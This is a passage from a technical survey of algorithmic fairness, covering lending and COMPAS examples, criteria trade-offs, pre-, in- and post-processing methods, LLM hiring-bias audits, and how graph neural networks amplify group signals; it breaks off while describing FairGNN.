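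Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a lender can discriminate deliberately by leaving out information. A bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers can score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If both groups repay at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated and the bank can use one threshold, yet it refuses creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas. An auditor who finds unequal error rates therefore has to check what information the lender left out, because checking calibration and the threshold would not reveal the omission.

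Even a well-informed lender with one threshold still pursues its own goals. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) criticises most definitions of algorithmic bias for treating bias as a departure from profit maximization, and proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is sometimes wrong. For example, a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. But they argue that equal error rates are a poor guide to setting those standards.

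### Doubts about the measured gap

Supporters of statistical parity doubt that the measured difference between the groups is real. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues named two opposing assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the data describe people accurately. "We're all equal" means that the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so a measured gap must have another cause.

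Suppose Group B would repay as often as Group A, but the bank's records don't show it. Equal error rates would then produce equal selection rates. Since the bank approves 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B, its true TPR or its true FPR must be lower in Group B. In that case, a parity check detects a gap in error rates that nobody can measure directly.

Mitchell and colleagues call such a mismatch between the data and the world statistical bias. They distinguish it from societal bias, an objectionable feature of the world that appears even in accurate data. Even a perfect measure of crime would reflect choices about what counts as a crime.

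The two kinds of bias need different remedies. If Group B's applicants repay more often than the records show, lending to more of them may cost the bank little. But if the records are right and past discrimination has made these applicants poorer, lowering Group B's threshold to reach Group A's 560 approvals would add 180 borrowers, of whom 126 would default.

Hedden proposes correcting this kind of injustice outside the predictor. A city that introduces a congestion charge can cut poorer drivers' taxes instead of exempting them from the charge. Similarly, a government can compensate a disadvantaged group, or a court can set different thresholds, while the predictor stays as accurate as possible. But Hedden concedes that the company that sells a predictor usually controls neither taxes nor thresholds. If nobody else will act, there may be good reason to change a predictor that is itself fair.

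Base rates may also depend on how decision-makers have treated the groups. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, review economic models in which two groups start out identical but come to behave differently because of what people believe about them. Suppose employers expect fewer qualified applicants from one group and require a higher test score from it. Its members then gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the employers' belief comes true. A calibrated score trained on the results would show a real difference that the employers had caused.

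### Choosing by context

Perhaps no criterion has to take priority everywhere. The choice can depend on who bears the mistakes, whether a positive prediction brings a benefit or a burden, and whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. Matsui Smola and Smola, for example, would consider prioritizing error rates in the courts and selection rates in recruitment.

Error rates give equal weight to every applicant who would have repaid but was refused a loan. Mitchell and colleagues note, however, that refusing a loan for education may do far more harm than refusing one for a holiday home. Two groups could therefore have equal false negative rates even though the refusals harm one group much more.

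Patty and Penn describe a case in which a benefit and a burden fall on the same group. In 2020, households in Chicago's majority-Black postcodes got tickets from traffic cameras at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas. But Black residents were also twice as likely to die in traffic accidents in 2017, so any safety benefit from the cameras would matter more to them. Patty and Penn suggest that the disparity may come from differences in speed limits and driving conditions across the city. If so, redesigning roads might help more than changing how the cameras issue tickets.

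Choosing by context lets people pick the criterion that supports the conclusion they want. A company can insist that its records are reliable and pick a criterion its product already meets, or a critic can dispute the records and pick one the product fails. The choice is more credible if people make and justify it before seeing the results.

### What a checklist cannot certify

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of compatible criteria can certify that two groups are alike, so an undecided developer cannot establish this by satisfying as many criteria as possible. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan about catching them all.

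Let X stand for everything the model knows about a person. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some function of X between two groups. For statistical parity, the function is 1 for everyone the classifier approves and 0 for everyone else. If X is distributed differently in the two groups and a finite list of these criteria holds exactly, at least one criterion outside the list fails.

The proof uses a tool called a kernel, which turns each group's distribution into a vector. With a suitable kernel, different distributions always give different vectors. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion is also a vector, v, and the gap it measures is the dot product of v and δ, so the criterion holds when v is at right angles to δ. Even if every criterion on the list holds, a criterion that points along δ will fail when the groups' distributions differ, because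 δ is then nonzero and its dot product with itself is positive.

Suppose applicants have incomes of 1, 2 or 3. Group A is evenly split among the three levels, while half of Group B earns 1 and half earns 3. Both groups average 2, so a criterion that compares average incomes holds, but a third of Group A earns 2 and no one in Group B does.

With only three income levels, however, the whole distribution matches if the average and the share of people earning 2 both match. In general, d − 1 suitable criteria are enough when X has d possible values, so the theorem concerns data with infinitely many possible values. A yes-or-no decision with a yes-or-no outcome has only four combinations, so if the base rate, TPR and FPR match, all the other rates match too.

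The theorem does not show that the remaining difference is unfair. If two groups of applicants differ in average height, for example, a criterion that compares heights will fail whatever the bank does. Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem also does not show that criteria conflict with one another, since it holds even when base rates are equal.

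Matsui Smola and Smola show that adding well-chosen criteria still shrinks the largest difference between groups that can remain. On the COMPAS data, the difference left after the best two criteria was too small to measure. Those two came from a mathematical analysis of the data, though, and an auditor's usual criteria may leave more undetected. Even an infinite list of criteria can miss differences. Calibration amounts to infinitely many conditions, but they involve only the score and the outcome, so two groups can satisfy all of them and differ in everything else.

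### Applying the arguments to COMPAS

COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, so in Hedden's view it passes the only one of the eleven tests that fairness might require. The score could still be unfair in other ways, for instance because its questionnaire, which leaves out race, includes questions about employment, housing and crimes by friends and family. Hu objects that a judge who reads one woman's score needs to know more than whether scores are calibrated by race.

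In ProPublica's data, Hellman's ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1.60 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. COMPAS wrongly flags Black defendants who do not reoffend at a higher rate than it misses those who do, and the reverse is true for white defendants. Hellman argues that this difference is a reason to look for biased data or an earlier injustice behind the scores.

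Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect error rates to differ if more Black defendants had high risk scores, and would ask whether those scores were accurate. They note that developers often train tools to predict arrests for violent offences, for which arrest records are probably less biased than for minor crimes.

Someone who believes that Black and white defendants reoffend equally often would want COMPAS to flag equal shares of both. To match the white rate of 34.8%, it would have to flag 888 fewer of the 3,696 Black defendants. If the recorded difference in reoffending is partly real, some of those 888 people will go on to reoffend, and part of the harm will fall on their victims.

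If the choice depends on context, the false positive rate deserves the most weight when courts use COMPAS to detain people. It is nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, which is a strong argument against using the scores this way, because the arrest records that might justify the difference are in doubt. But if a court used the same scores to offer drug counselling or help finding a job, the people who lost out would be reoffenders with low scores, and white reoffenders are more likely than Black ones to get a low score.

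## How is a classifier made to meet a criterion, and at what cost?

A developer can make a classifier meet a criterion at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model trains, and post-processing changes the decisions of the finished model. Narla notes that companies often have no access to the training, for example when a vendor supplies the model, so they can only use post-processing.

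### Changing the data

In the lending records, 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B repay. A model trained on them can learn to mark down Group B, or any feature that goes with membership of it. Kamiran and Calders proposed reweighting the records so that group and outcome become independent, without altering any record. Each record counts for more or less in training according to a weight, which the documentation of Holistic AI, a software toolkit, defines as the expected share of such records divided by the observed share:

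weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Each group has 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants, and 45% of all applicants would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, each group would have 450 repayers and 550 defaulters.

| | Weight of a repayer | Weight of a defaulter |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 / 600 = 0.75 | 550 / 400 = 1.375 |
| Group B | 450 / 300 = 1.5 | 550 / 700 = 0.786 |

The weighted repayment rate is 0.45 in both groups, but the resulting decisions need not satisfy parity. Suppose the bank trains a model on the four-valued score alone and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying exceeds 0.5. The weights shift the estimates, but none of them crosses 0.5, so the gap in selection rates stays at 0.18. If the model also uses the group, its estimate for people in Group A who score 0.6 falls to 0.45, so the bank refuses them. The selection rates are then 0.48 and 0.38.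 A gap of 0.10 remains because the weights apply only in training. Each applicant counts once when the bank makes decisions, and more applicants in Group A have high scores.

### Changing the training

A developer can instead build the criterion into training by penalizing the gap between groups. Many such penalties work with only one type of model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a method that works with any learning program that accepts a different cost for each example. For statistical parity, it runs as follows:

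1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. Add a charge for approving people from a group with a high rate, and a discount for a group with a low one.
4. Retrain with these costs, measure again and adjust the charges.
5. Stop when further rounds would change little. For each applicant, the final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random.

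In the lending example the groups are the same size, so a charge of δ for each approval in Group A is matched by a discount of δ for each approval in Group B. If every mistake costs 1, approving someone in Group A who repays with probability r has an expected cost of (1 − r) + δ, and refusing them has an expected cost of r. The bank therefore approves people in Group A when r is above (1 + δ) / 2 and people in Group B when r is above (1 − δ) / 2.

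At δ = 0.4 these cutoffs are 0.7 and 0.3. Just below that charge, the bank approves 480 people in Group A and 380 in Group B. Just above it, the bank also approves the 200 people in Group B who score 0.3, which raises that group's total to 580. Neither classifier satisfies parity, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected 480 approvals in each group. The bank then makes 456 mistakes on average, the fewest possible under parity with this score.

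The method needs each person's group during training but not afterwards. If the classifier doesn't use the group when making predictions, it can only shift approvals through features that differ between the groups. The same procedure handles equalized odds, with separate penalties for repayers and defaulters. It cannot handle calibration or predictive parity, because those criteria compare people who received the same prediction, and the predictions change in every round.

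Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with others on records of income, reoffending, bar exams and Dutch occupations. Most approaches removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although errors rose noticeably on the Dutch data. Reweighting often left a substantial parity gap. Post-processing left gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than their method did at a similar gap. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which compares 1,000 models per dataset, reports a worse trade-off for pre-processing, finding that changing the data can reduce disparity but with a dramatic loss of accuracy.

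### Features that hide the group

A more ambitious approach trains a model to convert each person's data into new features, Z, that do not reveal the group. Any classifier that uses only Z would then satisfy statistical parity, whoever built it. In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict the group from Z, and the developer penalizes the first model whenever the second succeeds. Alternatively, the developer can penalize the statistical distance between the two groups' distributions of Z.

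"Hiding the group" can mean that Z has the same distribution in both groups overall, which guarantees statistical parity. It can also mean that Z has the same distribution among repayers in both groups, and likewise among defaulters, which guarantees equalized odds. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, features that meet both conditions carry no predictive signal.

The reason is the same as for the conflict between parity and equalized odds. Even if repayers have the same distribution of Z in both groups, and so do defaulters, the group with more repayers has a different overall distribution unless Z is unrelated to repayment. For example, suppose Z records steady employment, which 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have in each group. Then 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B have it, so knowing Z gives some information about a person's group.

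For partial hiding, a developer can start from features that satisfy equalized odds and replace them with a constant for a random share of people. If the bank ignored the features of a random half of its applicants and refused that half, its TPR and FPR would fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. This would halve the parity gap to 0.09, but it would also halve the signal. When error rates are equal across groups, the bound by Matsui Smola and Smola allows no more signal at that gap.

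A developer who cannot have both kinds of hiding must choose between them. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, using five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They deleted half of the positive examples from the group with fewer of them to widen the differences in base rates. AUROC is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

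| Data | Features | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Group hidden overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| | Group hidden within outcomes | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| | Group hidden overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| | Group hidden within outcomes | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
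| X-rays for enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| | Group hidden overall | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| | Group hidden within outcomes | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Hiding the group overall nearly removed the parity gap, but on Adult Income and the Dutch census it greatly reduced accuracy and widened the gap in error rates. Hiding the group only among people with the same outcome reduced accuracy little. On the X-rays and COMPAS, even overall hiding narrowed the equalized-odds gap. Parikh and colleagues explain such gains by saying that ordinary models encode more about the group than prediction requires, so removing the excess can help. No method hid the group completely, since separately trained models could still guess it from the hidden features slightly better than chance.

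Overall hiding also stops working when base rates shift, because selection rates, unlike error rates, depend on base rates. Parikh and colleagues trained features on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with increasingly different base rates. The parity gap under overall hiding grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap under hiding within outcomes stayed at or below 0.05.

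Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no features can guarantee parity for every pool of applicants. Any useful classifier approves some kinds of people and refuses others, so selection rates will differ if a branch's applicants from Group A are mostly of the kind the classifier approves and those from Group B are mostly of the kind it refuses. Even for a fixed pool, no features can guarantee equalized odds for two different prediction tasks and still allow accurate predictions for both, except in trivial cases. A regulator therefore cannot clean a dataset once and declare it safe for all later uses.

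### Changing the decisions

Hardt and colleagues leave the data and the model alone and adjust the thresholds. Suppose that a default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns, so a loan pays only if the chance of repayment is above 0.75. With one threshold for everyone, the bank approves only applicants who score 0.9, and its error rates are very unequal. The possible thresholds give these points on the two groups' ROC curves:

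| Lowest score approved | Group A: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12, 0.72 | 0.006, 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.40, 1.00 |

To reach equalized odds, the bank proceeds in four steps:

1. Join each group's points with straight lines, starting from (0, 0), where the bank approves nobody. The bank can reach any point on a line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its ends.
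2. Keep only the points that both groups can reach. At each FPR, the lower of the two curves sets the highest possible TPR. Here that is Group A's curve up to an FPR of 0.04 and Group B's curve from there to 0.20.
3. Choose the most profitable point on this shared boundary, which is an FPR of 0.04 and a TPR of 0.24.
4. Find the rule that puts each group there. In Group A, the bank approves a random third of the people who score 0.9. In Group B, it approves all 40 people who score 0.9 and a random 60 of the 340 who score 0.6.

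Equal opportunity requires only that the TPRs match, so the groups can be at different points on their own curves. When scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group is enough, without a lottery. The table compares the most profitable rule under each criterion, counting the earnings from one repaid loan as 1.

| Criterion | Loans (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
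| None | 480, 40 | 0.72, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.006 | 312 |
| Equal opportunity | 480, 340 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.12, 0.18 | 132 |
| Equalized odds | 160, 100 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.04, 0.04 | 84 |
| Statistical parity | 380, 380 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.095, 0.20 | 48 |

Equal opportunity leaves Group A's loans unchanged and adds riskier loans in Group B. Equalized odds mostly cuts loans instead, refusing two thirds of Group A's safest applicants. Under parity, any common selection rate from 4% to 38% earns 48, and the table shows 38%. All these losses would shrink if the score predicted better in Group B.

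Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is the best possible estimate from a person's features and group, adjusting its thresholds gives the lowest expected loss of any classifier with equalized odds, so retraining would gain nothing. Real scores fall short of this ideal. Agarwal and colleagues point out that post-processing methods such as this one may therefore miss the most accurate fair classifier, and that they require each person's group at decision time.

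That need creates a legal risk. Thresholds that depend on race or sex treat people differently because of a protected attribute, which American law calls disparate treatment, and they may be unlawful even when they are meant to reduce a disparity. The 1991 ban on ranking job-seekers within their own ethnic group covered a closely related practice. Avoiding explicit thresholds may not solve the problem, since Parikh and colleagues note that hiding the group can also require a model to treat similar people from different groups differently.

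### Post-processing in eight evaluations

Narla tested threshold adjustment in eight evaluations, using a tool from the open-source library Fairlearn. Narla trained up to three kinds of model in each evaluation, 21 models in all, and set thresholds separately for statistical parity and for equalized odds. The table gives the gaps before and after adjustment for one kind, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Each gap is the largest between any two groups.

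| Data | Groups | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.857 → 0.571 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Census income | Race | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school | Race | 0.351 → 0.030 | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Law school, prepared differently | Race | 0.342 → 0.014 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 0.024 → 0.018 | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Farm loans | Business type | 0.009 → 0.031 | 0.073 → 0.177 |
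| Health survey | Race | 0.092 → 0.013 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| School maths | Sex | 0.237 → 0.215 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

Across all the models, the adjustment narrowed the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05. Narla recommends measuring the gap before applying any constraint, because the farm-loan models were almost at parity and the adjustment made them worse.

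The five failures among the large gaps came from problems of measurement or method. Four were on COMPAS and the census, where very small groups determined the largest gap. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Among groups of at least 30 people, the parity gap narrowed for every model on both datasets, and for gradient boosting on the census it fell from 0.302 to 0.078. The fifth failure was a random forest, another method that combines decision trees, on the school data. It had memorized its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records did not suit new students, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.007.

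Narla could measure lost accuracy in five evaluations. The loss was at most 0.035 on COMPAS and the census, and between 0.071 and 0.133 on the health survey. On the law school data, the tool cut the parity gap by 96 to 97% for three models, but accuracy fell by 0.159 for gradient boosting and only 0.010 for the random forest. These figures overstate the accuracy lost to fairness by an unknown amount, because the tool also changed the goal. The original models used a default threshold, while the adjusted ones maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR.

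With the consumer loans, the gap closed without anyone benefiting. Gradient boosting at first flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The adjustment brought this ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate. An auditor who checked only the ratio would have missed this increase.

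### Limits from the task, the data and the model

Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that some disparity remains whichever method a developer chooses. Than measures this disparity as the ratio of the groups' average costs, such as their error rates, and identifies three sources of it.

The task may be harder for one group. If even the best possible rule makes errors in that group, equalizing error rates keeps the overall rate from falling below that group's minimum. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a bank could predict perfectly for Group A but would be wrong about at least 20% of Group B. Equal error rates would then require an overall error rate of at least 20%, when 10% was achievable.

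Limited data can cause disparity even when a perfect rule exists. Than proves that for any learning method, there is a task with a perfect rule on which the expected cost ratio is at least one quarter. The bound is weak, because two groups with equal costs have a ratio of 1 and also meet it. More practically, Than points out that small groups supply few examples, and that requiring nearly equal ratios can take exponentially more data.

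Finally, the type of model may be too simple to describe one group's behaviour, in which case more data will not close the gap.

### Language models that screen job applicants

An employer that screens applicants with a language model usually cannot retrain it, and the gaps between groups can change whenever the supplier releases a new version. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back fictitious applicants for real American entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. Because the qualifications were identical, the gap in callback rates measures departure from conditional parity without data on who would have done the job well.

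GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from changes in how companies train models after the initial stage, but they did not test this.

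The direction of a gap also depends on the decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories, education and skills, and asked for a salary estimate. Every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3% on average, partly because the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

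## How can a network make predictions differ by group?

The bank in the lending example judges each applicant by their own record. Some models also use a person's links to other people. Linked people often belong to the same group, so these models can infer a person's protected attribute from their friends even when it isn't in the data.

### Predicting a user's field of work

In node classification, a model predicts a label for each node of a network, such as each person in a social network. A common test dataset is Pokec-n, a sample of 66,569 users of the Slovak social network Pokec. The model's inputs are 266 features of each user, the links between users, and the field of work of some users, reduced to two classes. It predicts the field of work of the rest. The protected attribute is the user's region, which also has two values.

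Few links connect users in the two regions. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a user has 16.53 neighbours (people the user is linked to) on average, of whom only 0.73 are in the other region, and that 46,134 users have no neighbours there.

Neither field of work is obviously the better outcome, so a gap on Pokec-n shows that predictions depend on region, but not that either region is worse off. The stakes are clearer when predicting whether a crowdsourcing platform should ban a worker, as Loveland and Koutra (2024) do in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*. They compare workers whose main language is English with everyone else.

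### The two gaps that graph papers report

Papers on networks usually report ΔSP, the gap in selection rates, and ΔEO, the gap in true positive rates. Many give them as percentages, so a ΔSP of 12.5 means 0.125. "EO" here stands for equal opportunity, not equalized odds, so ΔEO does not cover false positive rates.

A model can exploit that omission by predicting the positive class for everyone. Both selection rates and both true positive rates are then 1, so ΔSP and ΔEO are zero. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one fairness method came close to this on a network of credit-card customers, 78% of whom have the positive label. The method's ΔSP was 0.005 and its ΔEO 0.004, but its false positive rate was 99.8%. Its accuracy was 78%, about the same as a model that always predicts the positive class.

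### What one layer does

A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that combines a node's own features with those of its neighbours. It works in layers. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the best-known designs, each layer does the following for every person:

1. Collect the features of the person's neighbours.
2. Average them together with the person's own features.
3. Multiply the averages by weights that the model learned in training, add up the results, and apply a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

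In symbols, if person i has features x and d neighbours, the new features are

x′ᵢ = f( W × (xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ) / (d + 1) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours j, W holds the weights and f is the nonlinear function. Researchers call the collecting and averaging "message passing".

Suppose one feature is age, and a 20-year-old has four friends aged 30, 34, 36 and 40. The average of the five ages is 32. If the layer multiplies this by 0.1 and subtracts 3, the result is 0.2. Without the friends, the same calculation would give −1, which the layer sets to 0. The weights are the same for everyone, so the two results differ only because of the friends' ages.

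The next layer repeats the steps on the new features. Each friend's features now include information from that friend's own friends, so two layers reach people two links away. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the model picks the label with the highest score.

Designs differ mostly in the second step. Some keep a person's own features separate from the neighbours' average, and *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes others that learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Without the averaging, the network is an ordinary neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Researchers often compare a GCN with an MLP to see what the links contribute.

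### How averaging can strengthen a group signal

Suppose a feature has a slightly higher average in Group A than in Group B, and the same spread in both. How well the feature reveals a person's group depends on the difference between the averages divided by the spread. Averaging the feature over neighbours reduces both the difference and the spread.

Let each person have d neighbours, a share h of whom belong to the person's own group. If the groups' averages are μ_A and μ_B, then

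- the typical neighbourhood average in Group A is hμ_A + (1 − h)μ_B,
- the typical neighbourhood average in Group B is hμ_B + (1 − h)μ_A,
- and the difference between them is (2h − 1)(μ_A − μ_B).

The spread shrinks too, because individual differences partly cancel out. Averaging d independent values divides the standard deviation by √d. The gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is therefore multiplied by (2h − 1)√d.

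With h = 0.8 and d = 16, averaging shrinks the difference between the group means to 0.6 of its original size and the spread within each group to a quarter, so the gap measured in standard deviations grows by a factor of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the feature is normally distributed in each group and the means start half a standard deviation apart, guessing a person's group from the feature would be right 60% of the time before averaging and 73% afterwards. The ΔSP of a classifier with its threshold halfway between the means would rise from 0.20 to 0.45.

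Averaging does not always have this effect. In *FMP*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) dispute the common belief that any tendency to link within groups makes matters worse. For random networks, they prove that a GCN-style average makes features more revealing about the group if, roughly, (2h − 1)²d > 1 and the groups are equally large. With 16 neighbours, h must be above 0.625 or below 0.375. The lower range counts because people whose neighbours mostly come from the other group are just as easy to identify. Jiang and colleagues add that the effect is larger when links are denser and when the groups are closer in size. It also grows with the size of the network, but only because they hold density fixed, which gives people in larger networks more neighbours.

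This calculation assumes that people's features are independent once we know their groups. Friends usually resemble each other in other ways too, so averaging removes less of the individual variation. If neighbours' features have a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the spread falls only by half and the factor drops from 2.4 to 1.2. At a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 0.9, so averaging slightly weakens the group signal.

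The calculation also uses the same mix of neighbours for everyone. On Pokec-n, about 69% of users have no neighbour in the other region, while the rest have 2.4 such neighbours on average. With the average figures, the formula predicts that a regional signal would become 3.7 times stronger, but Jiang and colleagues measured a ΔSP of only 0.035 for a GCN on this dataset.

A second layer would square the factor, from 2.4 to 5.8, if everyone's friends had different friends. In practice their groups of friends overlap, so the second round of averaging cancels less noise than the first.

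In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a GCN picks up the group this way. They used Pokec-z, a companion sample from the same site, and trained an MLP and a GCN to predict users' labels without giving either model the region. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict the region from its output. The classifier put everyone in the larger region when it used the MLP's output, but was much more accurate with the GCN's output for users whose neighbours were mostly from the smaller region. The GCN had therefore learned information about the protected attribute even though it had been removed from the data.

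### Group homophily and label homophily

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a characteristic. Group homophily is the share of links that join people from the same group, and label homophily is the share that join people with the same label. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports a group homophily of 0.96 and a label homophily of 0.75 for Pokec-n. In a network of about 400 basketball players linked on Twitter, group homophily by nationality is 0.73, and label homophily is 0.40, where the label is whether a player earns more than the median. Random links would give about 0.5 for a label that splits people in half, so neighbours in this network are a poor guide to salary.

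Label homophily is the reason to average. By the same calculation as before, with h now the label homophily, averaging makes people with different labels (2h − 1)√d times easier to tell apart. The effect on fairness depends on how the two kinds of homophily compare.

Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. If scores did not differ by group, the bank would approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, but scores are a quarter of a standard deviation higher in Group A. The bank replaces each applicant's score with the average score of 16 neighbours and keeps its threshold in the middle. Label and group independently affect which applicants are linked. Because the base rates are equal, ΔSP and ΔEO are the same.

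| Label homophily | Group homophily | Accuracy | ΔSP and ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | No averaging | 80% | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 95% | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 94% | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 74% | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.29 |

If people link without regard to group, averaging over neighbours raises accuracy, and it removes the gap in predictions between groups because everyone's neighbours are the same mix of the two groups. At a group homophily of 0.80, the group signal becomes 2.4 times stronger, but the gap hardly changes because the label signal also doubles, leaving few people close enough to the threshold for the group difference to change their prediction. At 0.96, the level on Pokec-n, accuracy and the gap both rise. Results are worst when group homophily is strong and label homophily is weak, because averaging then makes the labels harder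 to tell apart and the groups easier to tell apart.

The equal base rates in this example make averaging look better than it would in many real cases. When base rates differ and error rates are equal, as in the original lending example, a better classifier has a larger ΔSP. A GNN can therefore increase ΔSP just by predicting better, so a rise in ΔSP alone does not show that it has learned to use group membership.

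### Setting the two kinds of homophily separately

Loveland and colleagues built artificial networks of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 links, setting label homophily and group homophily independently to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They made ten networks for each combination and trained each model three times on each network. Labels and groups were balanced and unrelated to each other, so the researchers attribute any gap between groups to the averaging.

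In their comparison, GCN and two similar designs, which blend a person's features with the neighbours', had larger gaps between groups than four designs that preserve more of the person's own information. This held in nearly every kind of neighbourhood, especially where one group made up at least 80% of the neighbours. The blending designs did worst relative to the others where label and group homophily diverged, with ΔSP worse by 18% and ΔEO by 35%. The other designs also predicted labels at least as accurately on these networks.

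In another test, Loveland and colleagues weakened the link between the features and the group while keeping group homophily high. Even when the group signal was a quarter of its original strength, the gaps for the blending designs were unchanged or only a couple of percent smaller. This fits the arithmetic above, in which many neighbours can turn a faint signal into a clear one. An auditor who finds only a weak correlation between each feature and the protected attribute therefore cannot conclude that a GNN trained on those features will ignore the attribute.

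Homophily also varies from person to person within a network, and a model learns weights that suit the typical neighbourhood. Loveland and Koutra analysed a one-layer GNN trained on data in which group and label coincide. They then compared two people with the same label, the same number of neighbours and the same share hᵢ of neighbours who have that label, but from different groups. The difference between their expected scores is proportional to

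(1 + d(2hᵢ − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1))

where h is the label homophily of the whole network. With d = 16 and h = 0.8, two people in neighbourhoods with hᵢ = 0.9 get a score difference 1.3 times that of two people in typical ones. At hᵢ = 0.3 the difference is half as large and favours the other group. Loveland and Koutra describe the difference as growing the further a neighbourhood departs from the average, but by their formula it first shrinks to zero as hᵢ falls, then reverses. Such reversals can hide in ΔSP, because a gap that favours one group in some neighbourhoods can cancel a gap that favours the other group elsewhere.

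## How do graph methods enforce statistical parity?

Averaging over neighbours in a graph can turn a small difference between groups into a large gap in selection rates. Developers can enforce parity by editing the graph before training, adding a fairness term to the training objective, or changing the averaging. Most methods from 2021 to 2024 adapted ideas from ordinary classifiers, such as adversarial training. Methods from 2025 and 2026 change the graph's links and the layers that do the averaging, where the problem arises.

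### Hiding the group from an adversary

FairGNN, which Dai and Wang (2020) introduced in *Say No to the Discrimination*, brings adversarial training to networks whose members rarely disclose their group. It has three parts:

- The classifier can be almost any GNN. It turns each person's features and links into a representation h, which is a list of numbers, and turns h into a score S, the predicted probability that Y = 1.
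- The estimator is a second GNN. It learns from the few people who disclosed their group and produces an estimate Â for everyone else.
- The adversary is a linear model D that predicts Â from h.

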